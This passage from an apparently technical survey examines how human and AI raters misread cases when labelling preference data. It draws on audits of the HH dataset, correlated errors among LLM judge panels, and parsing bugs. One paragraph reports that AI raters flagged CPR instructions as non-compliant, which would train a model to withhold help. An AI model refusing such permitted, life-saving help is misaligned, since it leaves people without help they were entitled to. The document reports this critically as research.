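Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can recover the information from a rater's activations, that the activations influence the verdict, and that the rater used the information when it reached its verdict. The probes support the first claim. To test the second, the researchers edited the activations of 41 raters while the raters ran, and the verdicts changed. They leave the third claim open, so they do not conclude that the raters understood the cases and gave the wrong answer anyway.

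A probe trained on human labels can predict the right preference from an AI rater's activations even if the rater misread the case and never formed that preference. Suppose a user asks for a one-line answer, and response B is a polished essay. The rater's activations might encode that the user asked for one line and that B is long, without the rater ever concluding that B ignores the request. The probe can learn to combine those two facts.

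When a contractor on Project Lily summarises a request correctly and then picks the worse response, the summary is clearer evidence of understanding than a probe result. The contractor wrote the summary, while a probe needs human labels to find anything. Even so, the probe results make a wrong verdict weaker evidence of a misreading. Raters that gave the wrong verdict contained some of the information needed for the right one, so counting all their errors as misreadings would probably overstate the misreading rate.

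The effect is also narrower than it appears from the headline figures. Across eight benchmarks, the probes helped most where response length predicted the human label. On hh-rlhf, a set of human preference labels collected by Anthropic, the raters' verdicts were right 55.1 percent of the time and the best probes only 56.3 percent. The probes gave no advantage on two tasks where the rater scored one answer at a time against a set of criteria. Human labels contain errors too, and a probe can't be expected to predict a label that came from a contractor's misreading. On ordinary preference data, then, a rater's wrong verdicts may have causes other than a signal lost on the way to the output.

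Researchers can identify response order as one cause of a rater's verdicts without looking inside the model. If a rater prefers A when A comes first and B when B comes first, no single belief about the user explains both verdicts. Averaging over both orders raised the raters' mean accuracy on the eight benchmarks from 57.7 to 62.5 percent.

### Disputes over what a principle means

A rater that has the facts of the case right and applies the principle can still face wording that allows two answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for such wording by generating over 300,000 user requests that force a choice between two values. In one, the user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. They collected responses from five OpenAI models and had three AI raters, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, check them against OpenAI's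 Model Spec. Each rater received the full specification, the request and one response, reasoned about possible violations, and then answered "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5 percent and Gemini 36.5 percent. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5 percent, Claude and Gemini on 72.4 percent, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8 percent. The researchers report a kappa of 0.42, conventionally considered moderate agreement. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, and it can be reconstructed from these percentages. The raters flagged 40 percent of responses on average, so two raters flagging at random at that rate would agree 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The actual pairs agreed 72 percent of the time on average, which gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42.

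Claude's higher flagging rate explains only part of its disagreement with o3. Its rate was 12.6 percentage points higher, but the two disagreed on 32.5 percent of responses. Claude therefore flagged a response that o3 passed in about 22.5 percent of all cases, and o3 flagged one that Claude passed in about 10 percent. This fits the researchers' observation that none of the three raters was consistently strict or lenient.

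Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification, and fewer from oversight or error. In one of their three examples, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provides it. o3 rates the response compliant because the curriculum contains no scientific falsehoods, while Claude rates it a violation of the factual accuracy principle because it leaves out two well-established theories. Both raters describe the response correctly but disagree about whether an omission can be inaccurate.

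Another user asks the model to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declines. Gemini accepts the refusal based on a passage that lets the assistant push back against requests that go against the user's interests. Claude rejects it based on a different passage in the same document, which allows the assistant to transform material the user supplies. This couldn't have happened in quite the same way with the 2022 method, which gave the rater a single principle for each comparison. A rater with the whole specification has more guidance but also more ways to justify either verdict.

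The disagreement in the remaining example is closer to a question of fact. A user asks a bank's chatbot for its formula for approving loans, and the model replies that it has no access to any bank's formula and offers a simplified educational version. o3 classifies this as financial advice and faults the response for lacking a disclaimer that the assistant isn't a licensed professional. Claude treats the statement that the example is educational as sufficient. Whether the specification requires a disclaimer here is a matter of interpretation, but anyone can check whether the response contains one by searching the text. If o3 had overlooked a disclaimer, its verdict would rest on a misreading, even though the dispute looks like a difference of principle. This kind of check is possible when raters write out their reasons.

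The researchers reached their conclusion by reading the disputes and using their judgment, and it applies to requests they designed to bring values into conflict. Raters would meet fewer real dilemmas in ordinary conversations, so oversights might make up a larger share of their disagreements.

AI raters can also take a principle too literally and reach a verdict its drafters wouldn't want. Ahmed and colleagues had AI raters check responses against individual statements from the specifications. One OpenAI statement tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer a disclaimer and generic advice instead of advice that could cause immediate injury if it is wrong. The raters marked several models non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. The researchers say the raters followed the statement's narrow wording and missed its spirit.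 They also think OpenAI worded the statement badly, which would mean the raters read it accurately. Either way, training on these verdicts would teach a model to withhold CPR instructions.

The CPR verdicts and the results with altered safety policies together suggest that the effect of a written principle is hard to predict. Raters followed their training when a policy conflicted with it, but they applied the statement in the CPR experiment literally even when that went against common sense. Neither problem came from getting the facts of the case wrong.

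### Why a panel of raters may repeat the mistake

Other raters can outvote one that misreads a case only if they don't misread it too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI raters misread the same items. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of these, the rater decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. These tasks are close to pure reading comprehension, so they model misreading better than most tests of preference do. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

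On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel, 84.2 to 77.7 percent and 91.2 to 88.7 percent. Nine raters with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94 percent of the time on the main dataset. The panel fell short because its models' errors were correlated, with an average correlation of 0.391 between two models. By the formula for effective sample size from the discussion of strained raters, the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

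Unanimity among models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items of the main dataset, and 29 of those answers, or 9.1 percent, were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong. The errors also tended to run in the same direction. On items that every model got wrong, about half of the errors were cases of seeing a contradiction where most people saw none. In a preference dataset, a shared misreading like this would look like a confident consensus.

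Some of the apparent errors may be defensible, since a model that differs from the majority of 100 people may match a large minority. But ambiguity can't explain the whole effect, because the panel still provided only about 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the stable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent raters, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights.

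The result also held for preference judgments. On 1,000 response pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, the panel was worth about two votes and scored 92.7 percent, against 95.5 percent for the best model. A panel can still be the safer choice when a developer has no correct answers to show which model is best, and earlier work that Kohli cites found that panels beat their average member. But a panel can't correct a misreading that most of its members share.

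Raters that often disagree don't necessarily make independent errors either. The nine models agreed only moderately overall, much like the three that checked OpenAI's specification, but still made many of the same mistakes. They could interpret a principle differently in one case and all miss the same line of a system message in another.

### Software faults that look like misreadings

Sometimes the rater reads the case correctly, but the program records its verdict incorrectly. In 2023, for example, Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, sorted the UltraFeedback dataset by score and found many responses with the maximum overall score of 10 next to a harshly negative critique. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), the company's report on GitHub, explained that the lowest scores, 1 or less, had become high ones such as 10, 8 or 7.5.

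One critique in the discussion concerns a request to act as a customer service chatbot for the bank Wells Fargo. The response was empty, and GPT-4 wrote that it "didn't follow the instruction" and contained no output at all. The critique shows that GPT-4 read the response correctly, whereas someone who had only the scores might have concluded that GPT-4 hadn't noticed it was empty. A contractor's summary can similarly show that a wrong label came from a slip.

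Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, roughly 3 percent of the dataset. The fault made the worst responses look like favourites and left most others alone, so the errors weren't random. A colleague of dvsrepo ran the critiques through a program that classifies text as positive or negative, to find high scores paired with negative critiques. The program rated the Wells Fargo critique as positive with 99 percent confidence, even though it was one of the plainest examples of a negative critique with a false high score.

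While the repair was under way, the company built a new version of the dataset from the average of GPT-4's four ratings. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports that the "chosen" response then differed in about half of all cases. That change is too large to come from a fault in 3 percent of the examples. GPT-4 evidently often gave its highest critique score to one response and its highest average rating to another. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) adds that GPT-4 frequently gave two responses identical scores, and that its preferences matched people's only 59 to 68 percent of the time. Ties, differences of taste and real misreadings could all contribute to that gap, and fixing the bug doesn't show how much each one contributes.

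A small parsing error can also reverse an AI rater's verdicts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. Their program searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT" first. Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every "incorrect" verdict as correct. The first run recorded 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no incorrect answers.

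The researchers noticed because they had read some of the transcripts and knew the model had made mistakes. They changed the program to match whole words and look for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they could repeat the grading in minutes without generating new answers.

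## What audits of preference datasets have found

A finished preference dataset doesn't record what a rater believed about a case, so auditors can't count misreadings from the data alone. They look for labels that seem wrong and try to work out what caused them. Some compare the labels with the scores of existing reward models. Others ask new people to judge the same cases and write down their reasons, or use statistical software to find labels that a model trained on the rest of the data would not have predicted.

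Most of the published audits examine Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which has about 160,800 training pairs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how crowdworkers produced it. For the helpful part, about 73 percent of the data, they asked a chatbot for advice and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more harmful* of two, so the less harmful one was recorded as "chosen". *Constitutional AI* instead says that crowdworkers were told to pick the more harmless response. If Chehbouni and colleagues are right, a rater who forgot to pick the more harmful response would have mislabeled a case despite understanding it.

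Chehbouni and colleagues manually classified 4,200 chosen responses from the harmless part. They judged 43.7 percent harmful and 44.5 percent harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable. They explain the harmful choices as cases where the alternative was worse. Because preference labels only compare responses, raters could have produced these percentages without misreading any scenario.

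### Eight reward models as referees

Finding wrong labels requires comparing the two responses. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this with eight reward models that were among the best on the RewardBench benchmark. For each HH label, they counted how many of the eight scored the chosen response above the rejected one.

| Reward models that agree with the label | Harmless part | Helpful part | Whole dataset |
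|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.02% | 6.78% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.94% | 14.23% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.74% | 36.59% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 22.29% | 42.40% | 37.07% |

Three or fewer of the eight reward models agreed with the label in 25.77 percent of pairs. That figure isn't the labels' error rate, because reward models make mistakes too. The eight scored between 76.9 and 89.0 percent on RewardBench overall, but between 50.7 and 76.8 percent on its hard chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50. The models also had to favour one response in every pair, even when both were bad. Yeh and colleagues think this partly explains the lower agreement on the harmless part of the dataset.

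The method is also circular, because at least five of the eight reward models had HH itself in their training data, according to Yeh and colleagues' descriptions. A reward model trained on raters' mistakes may repeat them. If many raters had preferred the crisis line because they overlooked who was asking, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to score such responses highly. Its scores would then agree with other labels based on the same misreading.

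The eight models are also not independent of one another. Six of them were trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, so they could share GPT-4's errors, much as the AI raters in Kohli's panel shared theirs. A group of models like this is best at finding isolated labels that go against a widely learned pattern. It can miss a misreading that the models share, and it can flag a correct label as wrong when the case is unusual.

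### Three people give their reasons

Yeh and colleagues then had three annotators judge a sample of 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table, with each 40 split evenly between the helpful and harmless parts. For each pair, the annotators could answer that the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad. Like the raters in Anthropic's original collection, they had no strict definition of "helpful" or "harmless", but they had to explain each answer, which the original raters did not.

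Annotators agreed with a label more often when more reward models had agreed with it, so the committee's votes were informative. The researchers then read the explanations to find the reasons for the suspect labels. They coded 64 percent of the pairs as clear mislabelling where no reward model agreed with the label and most annotators overruled it. In another 18 percent of these pairs, both responses were harmful, wrong or irrelevant. The rest involved subjective questions, different criteria, or different thresholds for the same criterion.

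In one pair from the group with no support, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The rater rejected a response that suggests a dog bed and toys, and chose one that begins, "Why don't you start by talking with your dog", and recommends letting the dog say what it needs. The label looks plainly wrong, but it is unclear why the rater chose it. They could have skimmed the question, clicked the wrong button or enjoyed the joke.

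A second example comes closer to misreading. A user who has been discussing ideas for dates says that board games are a great one and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In the chosen response, the assistant says it is an expert on board games and offers to help design one. The rejected response suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. In their main text, Yeh and colleagues describe the question as a request for "other activities", but the user could also have meant other board games. A rater who took the question that way would have resolved an ambiguity, not misread the case. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity in their appendix, but reply that the chosen response doesn't recommend any board games either. The rater may have missed that and so misread the response.

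Another pair coded as a mistake is more debatable. The user wants to organise a funeral service for a friend who has lost a relative. The chosen response says to contact a funeral provider, and the rejected one says to find out first what the friend wants. The annotators found the rejected response more respectful. A rater could understand the scenario fully and still prefer the chosen one because it answers the question more directly.

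The new annotators gave all these explanations, which show why they thought the label was wrong but not what the original rater was thinking. To identify a misreading, an auditor would need some record of how the original rater read the scenario, such as the summaries that contractors write on Project Lily.

New annotators also make mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a test in which people relabelled pairs that already had carefully verified human labels. Without AI tools to check facts, they matched the verified label on 81 percent of objective tasks and 76 percent of subjective ones. If the verified labels for the objective tasks were all correct, an auditor relying on these people would have reported almost one in five as wrong. People working with language models and examples retrieved for each case did better, at 93 and 84 percent. Taking the majority of three annotators, as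 Yeh and colleagues did, also removes some individual mistakes, but not those the annotators share.

### What the 64 percent amounts to

The 64 percent applies to a small part of the dataset. If it held for every label that no reward model supported, the clear mistakes in that group would make up

0.64 × 7.11% ≈ 4.6%

of HH, or roughly 7,300 training pairs. This is a ceiling for the group, because it assumes that annotators would overrule every label in it. The percentages that Yeh and colleagues publish fit a total of 33 overruled pairs out of the 40 they sampled, 21 of them coded as clear mislabelling. On that reconstruction, the mistakes amount to 21/40 of the group, or about 3.7 percent of the dataset.

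Forty pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for 21 out of 40 runs from about 37 to 67 percent, which corresponds to between 2.7 and 4.8 percent of the dataset. The interval accounts only for chance in which pairs were sampled, not for doubtful coding decisions such as the funeral example, or for the fact that half the sample came from the harmless part, which supplies only about 30 percent of the group.

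It is unknown how many of these mistakes came from misreadings. If a quarter of the 4.6 percent did, misreadings would account for wrong labels on about 1 percent of the dataset, and if three quarters did, about 3.4 percent, but there is no evidence for either fraction.

The calculation also leaves out mistakes in the rest of the dataset, where one or more reward models may have agreed with a mistaken label by chance or because they had learned the same error. If only a tenth of the labels that one to three models agreed with were clear mistakes, they would add 1.9 percentage points. The share of clear mistakes in HH as a whole may therefore be well above 4.6 percent.

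### Statistical detection of suspect labels

Statistical methods can flag likely label errors without an outside judge. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used one called confident learning, which the open-source software Cleanlab implements. It trains classifiers on different parts of the data so that each label is predicted by a model that wasn't trained on it. It uses these predictions to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many, starting with those whose recorded class is least probable relative to the most probable alternative. For example, a preference pair would rank near the top if the classifier gave the recorded winner a probability of 0.1 and the other response 0.9.

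Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ten standard datasets of images, text and sound, none of which contained preference labels. They showed flagged items to five crowdworkers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. By that standard, an average of 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong across the datasets, ranging from 15 of 100 for a set of handwritten digits to 275 of 307 for a set of sound clips. Because many flagged labels were correct, a flagged label still needs to be checked, and the share of labels flagged is not an error rate.

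The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It allows annotators to mistake tigers for cheetahs more often than for CD players, but it treats every tiger image as equally likely to be mislabeled. For preference data, this means assuming that a rater is as likely to make a mistake on a one-line question as on a long conversation with a crucial fact in the middle, which is roughly true of random flips but far from true of misreadings.

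In the nurse's case, the software could flag the wrong rater. If the user is at risk in most of the dataset's conversations about dangerous medicines, and the crisis line is the better response, a classifier trained on them would probably predict the same label here. The software would then flag the careful rater, who chose the informative answer, and pass the one who skipped the system message. Northcutt and colleagues saw similar failures with images. For example, the software flagged a correctly labelled photograph of an aeroplane because it showed the view from the cockpit.

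The share of flagged labels also varies widely between preference datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five of them. It flagged 1.44 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58 percent of HelpSteer, 6.09 percent of UltraFeedback, 38.97 percent of HH and 47.77 percent of SHP. They call these figures estimated noise ratios.

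The 39 percent figure for HH probably overstates how many labels Anthropic's raters got wrong. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for the dataset, twice the number of training pairs, so the software evidently assessed each response separately from the one it was paired with. Raters would prefer a mediocre response to nonsense but not to a good answer. A classifier given only the mediocre response can't determine which comparison the raters made, so it will flag many correct labels as likely errors. A high percentage may only mean that the labels are hard to predict from the information the classifier receives.

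Three years earlier, the company behind Cleanlab had published its own look at HH in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, a post promoting its commercial product (Mauck and Mueller, 2023). The post presents two suspect pairs. In one, the user asks how to make a piñata. The rejected response explains how, while the chosen one only describes what a piñata is. Mauck and Mueller write that the rater "just accidentally made a mistake" and that they found many more pairs in which the preferred response describes the subject without answering the question.

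The vendor gives no count or error rate, and has every reason to choose striking examples. Still, the examples repeatedly show raters preferring descriptions to answers. Accidental clicks should favour the two about equally, whereas a rater who noticed "piñata" and missed "how to make" would tend to favour descriptions. The pattern would therefore be some evidence of misreading if it held in a random sample of mistakes. But software produced this list, so the pattern may only reflect the kind of mistake that the software finds easily.

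### Flipping the suspect labels

Another approach is to reverse suspect labels and see whether a model trained on the result improves. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLTHF* while preparing data for a method that combines AI and human labelling. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH, then reversed every label where the model scored the rejected response higher. This changed 25 percent of the labels. The same procedure changed 20 percent of the labels in TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

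Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the original and the flipped labels by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference labels without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model. On HH, the model trained on the original labels won 51.0 percent of the comparisons, and the model trained on the flipped labels won 55.7 percent. On TL;DR, the figures were 59.4 and 60.2 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled.

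The TL;DR result is weak evidence because each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, and chance alone could easily produce a one-percentage-point difference in a sample that size. The HH difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't mean that 25 percent of the labels were wrong. Flipping that many labels would correct more than it spoiled if just over half of them, or about 12.5 percent of the dataset, had been wrong.

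Even that figure assumes that the higher win rate comes from more accurate labels. The flipped labels all agree with one reward model, so they are more consistent than the originals and probably easier to learn from. The AI judge and the reward model might also favor some of the same traits in responses. Researchers use indirect tests like this because, as *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) points out, there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct. That benchmark also evaluates cleaning methods by how well models trained on the cleaned data perform.

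The reward model in this test had been trained on the same labels it was correcting. If most raters misread a certain kind of case in the same way, the model would learn their judgment as the rule and reverse the labels of the few who read carefully. The 25 percent figure also gives little independent confirmation of the 25.77 percent that Yeh and colleagues found, because both count labels that contradict reward models' scores, and most of those models had been trained on HH.

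### AI arbitrators

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a Google study, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to flag suspect labels in HH and an AI model to judge them. For each HH pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They measured how probable a language model considered the recorded label, first without seeing any similar pair and then after seeing one of them with its label. They flagged the 8,500 labels whose probability shifted most unusually. Gemini 3.1 Pro then examined each flagged label beside the similar pair that had lowered its probability most, and decided whether either label was objectively wrong.

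Gemini rejected 32.4 percent of the flagged labels and 14.9 percent of randomly chosen ones. It rejected 19.7 percent in a smaller random sample from the same data and 18.4 percent in one from HH's held-out test data. The random samples come closest to an error rate for the whole dataset, and they suggest that a strong AI judge would reject between one in seven and one in five labels. No person checked Gemini's verdicts on the training data.

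Other AI judges often disagreed with Gemini. Song and colleagues also gave 448 of the test comparisons to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini judged the label wrong in 38.4 percent of them, Llama in 35.0 percent and Claude in 25.2 percent, and all three reached the same verdict on only 48 percent. Because the verdicts were yes-or-no, this means that two judges agreed 65 percent of the time on average. Random verdicts at the same rates would agree about 56 percent of the time, so kappa is only about 0.2. An error rate from any one model depends heavily on how strict that model is.

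Gemini may also have applied a different standard from the raters. Its instructions gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of a guideline, while the raters of the helpful part had to choose the more helpful response, so a label could follow their instructions and still conflict with Gemini's.

The study sorts the faulty labels by what was wrong with the chosen response, such as dangerous advice, invented facts, needless evasion or text that breaks off. In one example, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive and adds, "I think I am finez." The chosen response suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected one suggests a bus or an Uber. The category "dangerous advice" doesn't show whether the rater overlooked the drinks, clicked the wrong option, or picked the more harmful response because they thought that was the task.

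Song and colleagues' audit of a second dataset, HelpSteer2, is more informative about misreadings, although it doesn't count them either. Raters there score single responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Gemini compared responses that had received a 4 with similar ones that had scored below 2, and confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs and 4 of 70 unflagged ones. The published examples of undeserved top scores include a list of invented academic papers and a set of wrong calendar dates. A rater could find those errors only by checking outside sources. In two other examples, one response ignores a required format and another supplies only questions when the user asked for questions and answers. A rater could see both failures by comparing the response with the request, so these are plausible misreadings. Sorting every confirmed error this way would at least show which ones raters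 could have caught using only the supplied material.

### How common misreading might be

None of these audits, including those from 2025 and 2026, records misreading as a separate cause. HH came from a leading laboratory, but it is four years old. There appears to be no published misreading rate for the data any leading laboratory uses now.

The nearest thing to an audit of such data comes from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique other models' answers. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. The raters had therefore missed real flaws, but this doesn't show that they misread the requests, because a rater can understand a request perfectly and still miss a flaw in the answer. The count also doesn't give an error rate,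 and the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters moved through the prompt and the two responses. Raters tended to skip the later part of a response, especially of the one they later rejected. Skipping text can lead raters to misread a response, and an audit of finished labels couldn't reveal that they had skipped it. But the study doesn't show how often raters formed false beliefs, since the first half of a bad response may be enough to judge it.

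Inconsistent ratings are weaker evidence of misreading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for similar prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. The median rater had gaps that large in more than half of their similar pairs in the PRISM dataset, and in about a third in PluriHarms. Some of those prompts may have differed in ways that justified the gap. Raters could also misread scenarios and still be consistent, for example by skipping every system message.

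Even an exact count of wrong labels wouldn't give the misreading rate m, because many misreadings leave the label unchanged. If d is the share of misreadings that reverse the label, the share of labels that misreading makes wrong is

w = m × d

Suppose, for illustration, that misreading caused half of the clear mistakes, which made up 4.6 percent of labels, and that one misreading in four reversed the label. Misreading would then have reversed 2.3 percent of labels and occurred in about 9 percent of cases, twice the share of clear mistakes. No audit has measured how often a misreading reverses the label. An auditor could estimate this by finding out what raters believed about a sample of cases, including those where their labels look right.

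## Telling a misreading from a real difference of opinion

Most papers on preference data report how often raters agree, because researchers can calculate it without knowing which response is right. But raters can agree because they misread a scenario in the same way, and they can disagree even when they all understood it perfectly, so the agreement rate is not a reliable measure of how accurate the labels are.

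### Agreement rates and kappa

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) checked crowdworkers' choices for the HH dataset against those of Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 comparisons. The two groups agreed about 63 percent of the time, which the team considered poor. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, also from 2022, contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group of contractors who hadn't taken the project's screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

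The 63 percent agreement doesn't mean that crowdworkers got 37 percent of the labels wrong. Bai and colleagues had let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and suspected that the 320 comparisons were an unrepresentative sample. Some of the mismatches could also be misreadings by the researchers, who had only the transcripts. The crowdworkers had written the users' messages, so they knew what they had wanted from the chatbot.

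For two newer datasets, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report kappa. It is 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each of about 12,000. Both figures use a version of kappa that takes the size of a disagreement into account:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

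On a five-step scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", a pair of raters one step apart counts as 1 in the average disagreement, and a pair at opposite ends counts as 16. A kappa of 0.268 means that the average disagreement was 73 percent as large as it would be if someone had shuffled each rater's verdicts among the cases. For HelpSteer2 the figure is 61 percent.

Turning any of these numbers into an error rate takes assumptions that the data can't confirm. Suppose that one response in each InstructGPT comparison really was better and that nobody could record a tie. Whenever two contractors disagreed, exactly one of them was wrong. They disagreed 27.4 percent of the time, so the average contractor was wrong at least 13.7 percent of the time. If both had the same error rate e and made their errors independently, they would agree with probability

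(1 − e)² + e²

which equals 0.726 when e is about 16 percent. But they may also have agreed on wrong answers for a shared reason, and then the error rate could be much higher. If neither response was better and the contractors simply had different tastes, there may have been no errors at all.

### How a shared misreading raises agreement

An invented example shows how widely raters can agree on a wrong response. A dataset has 1,000 cases, each with one better response. In 850 of them, raters pick the better response 90 percent of the time. The other 150 contain an easily missed line, like the one about nurses in the hospital's system message, which leads 80 percent of raters to pick the wrong response. A typical rater gets 765 of the ordinary cases and 30 of the others right, for an accuracy of 79.5 percent.

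Two raters working separately agree on an ordinary case if both are right (0.9² = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1² = 0.01), which makes 82 percent. On a case with the easily missed line, they agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68 percent of the time, mostly on the wrong response. Over the whole dataset, that gives

0.85 × 0.82 + 0.15 × 0.68 = 0.799

or 79.9 percent agreement. If raters made the same number of errors but spread them evenly over all 1,000 cases, agreement would be only 0.795² + 0.205² = 67.4 percent.

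| | Errors concentrated in 150 cases | Same errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Agreement between two raters | 79.9% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 85.1% | 93.8% |

A developer who judged the two datasets by agreement would prefer the one with the shared misreading, although it is harder to repair. Developers commonly combine several raters' labels by majority vote, which works well on errors that are spread evenly. On the 150 difficult cases, the chance that at least three of five raters are misled is

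10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

so the majority is wrong in 94 percent of them, or about 141 cases, compared with about 7 of the 850 ordinary ones. Hiring more raters would correct most of those 7 and make the other 141 look more certain.

Adding raters makes the majority verdict more accurate only if the line misleads fewer than half of them. If it misled 40 percent instead of 80, a majority of five would be wrong in about 32 percent of the difficult cases, and a larger panel would be wrong less often. If it misleads more than half, each additional rater makes the wrong verdict more likely.

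Unanimity doesn't solve the problem either. All five raters would agree in about 551 of the 1,000 cases, and they would be wrong in 49 of those, or about 9 percent. Nearly all of the 49 would be cases with the easily missed line. Kohli's nine AI raters were unanimously wrong at a similar rate on his main dataset.

If developers also use agreement to decide which raters to keep, they could dismiss the more careful readers. A rater who always notices the line and gets all 150 difficult cases right, but is otherwise typical, would be right 91.5 percent of the time and agree with a typical colleague only 72.7 percent of the time. A rater who never notices the line would be right 76.5 percent of the time but agree with a typical colleague 81.7 percent of the time.

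More sophisticated methods can have the same weakness. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes a family of statistical models that grew out of Dawid and Skene's 1979 work. These models assume each item has one hidden correct answer, and they estimate the answers and each annotator's reliability together. Since both estimates come from the same votes, a model with no other information about the 150 cases would tend to take the majority's answer as correct and count the careful rater's answers as mistakes.

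The calculation assumes that raters work independently and that ordinary cases are all equally hard. Nobody has measured how many cases in a real preference dataset contain a line that misleads most raters. The example shows only that raters can agree around 80 percent of the time, more than in any of the 2022 figures, even when the majority is wrong in almost every case of a certain kind.

### Disagreement as a difference in taste

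Zhang and colleagues, who also studied why raters disagree, counted a pair as diverging if its raters preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where every verdict was a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

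The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset by cause, and a pair could have more than one. The most common cause was disagreement over how long a response should be, which appeared in 38 percent of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 ones. Formatting was a cause in 20 and 32 percent, and prompts that left the task unclear were a cause in 20 and 22 percent.

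One of the unclear prompts asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths. In the other, it displays a database prompt and waits for a command. A rater could prefer either after reading every word, since the user didn't say which kind of pretending they wanted.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75 percent of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. If they are right, a developer who treats the minority's labels as noise discards real opinions. They recommend that reward models predict the distribution of opinions instead of a single winner.

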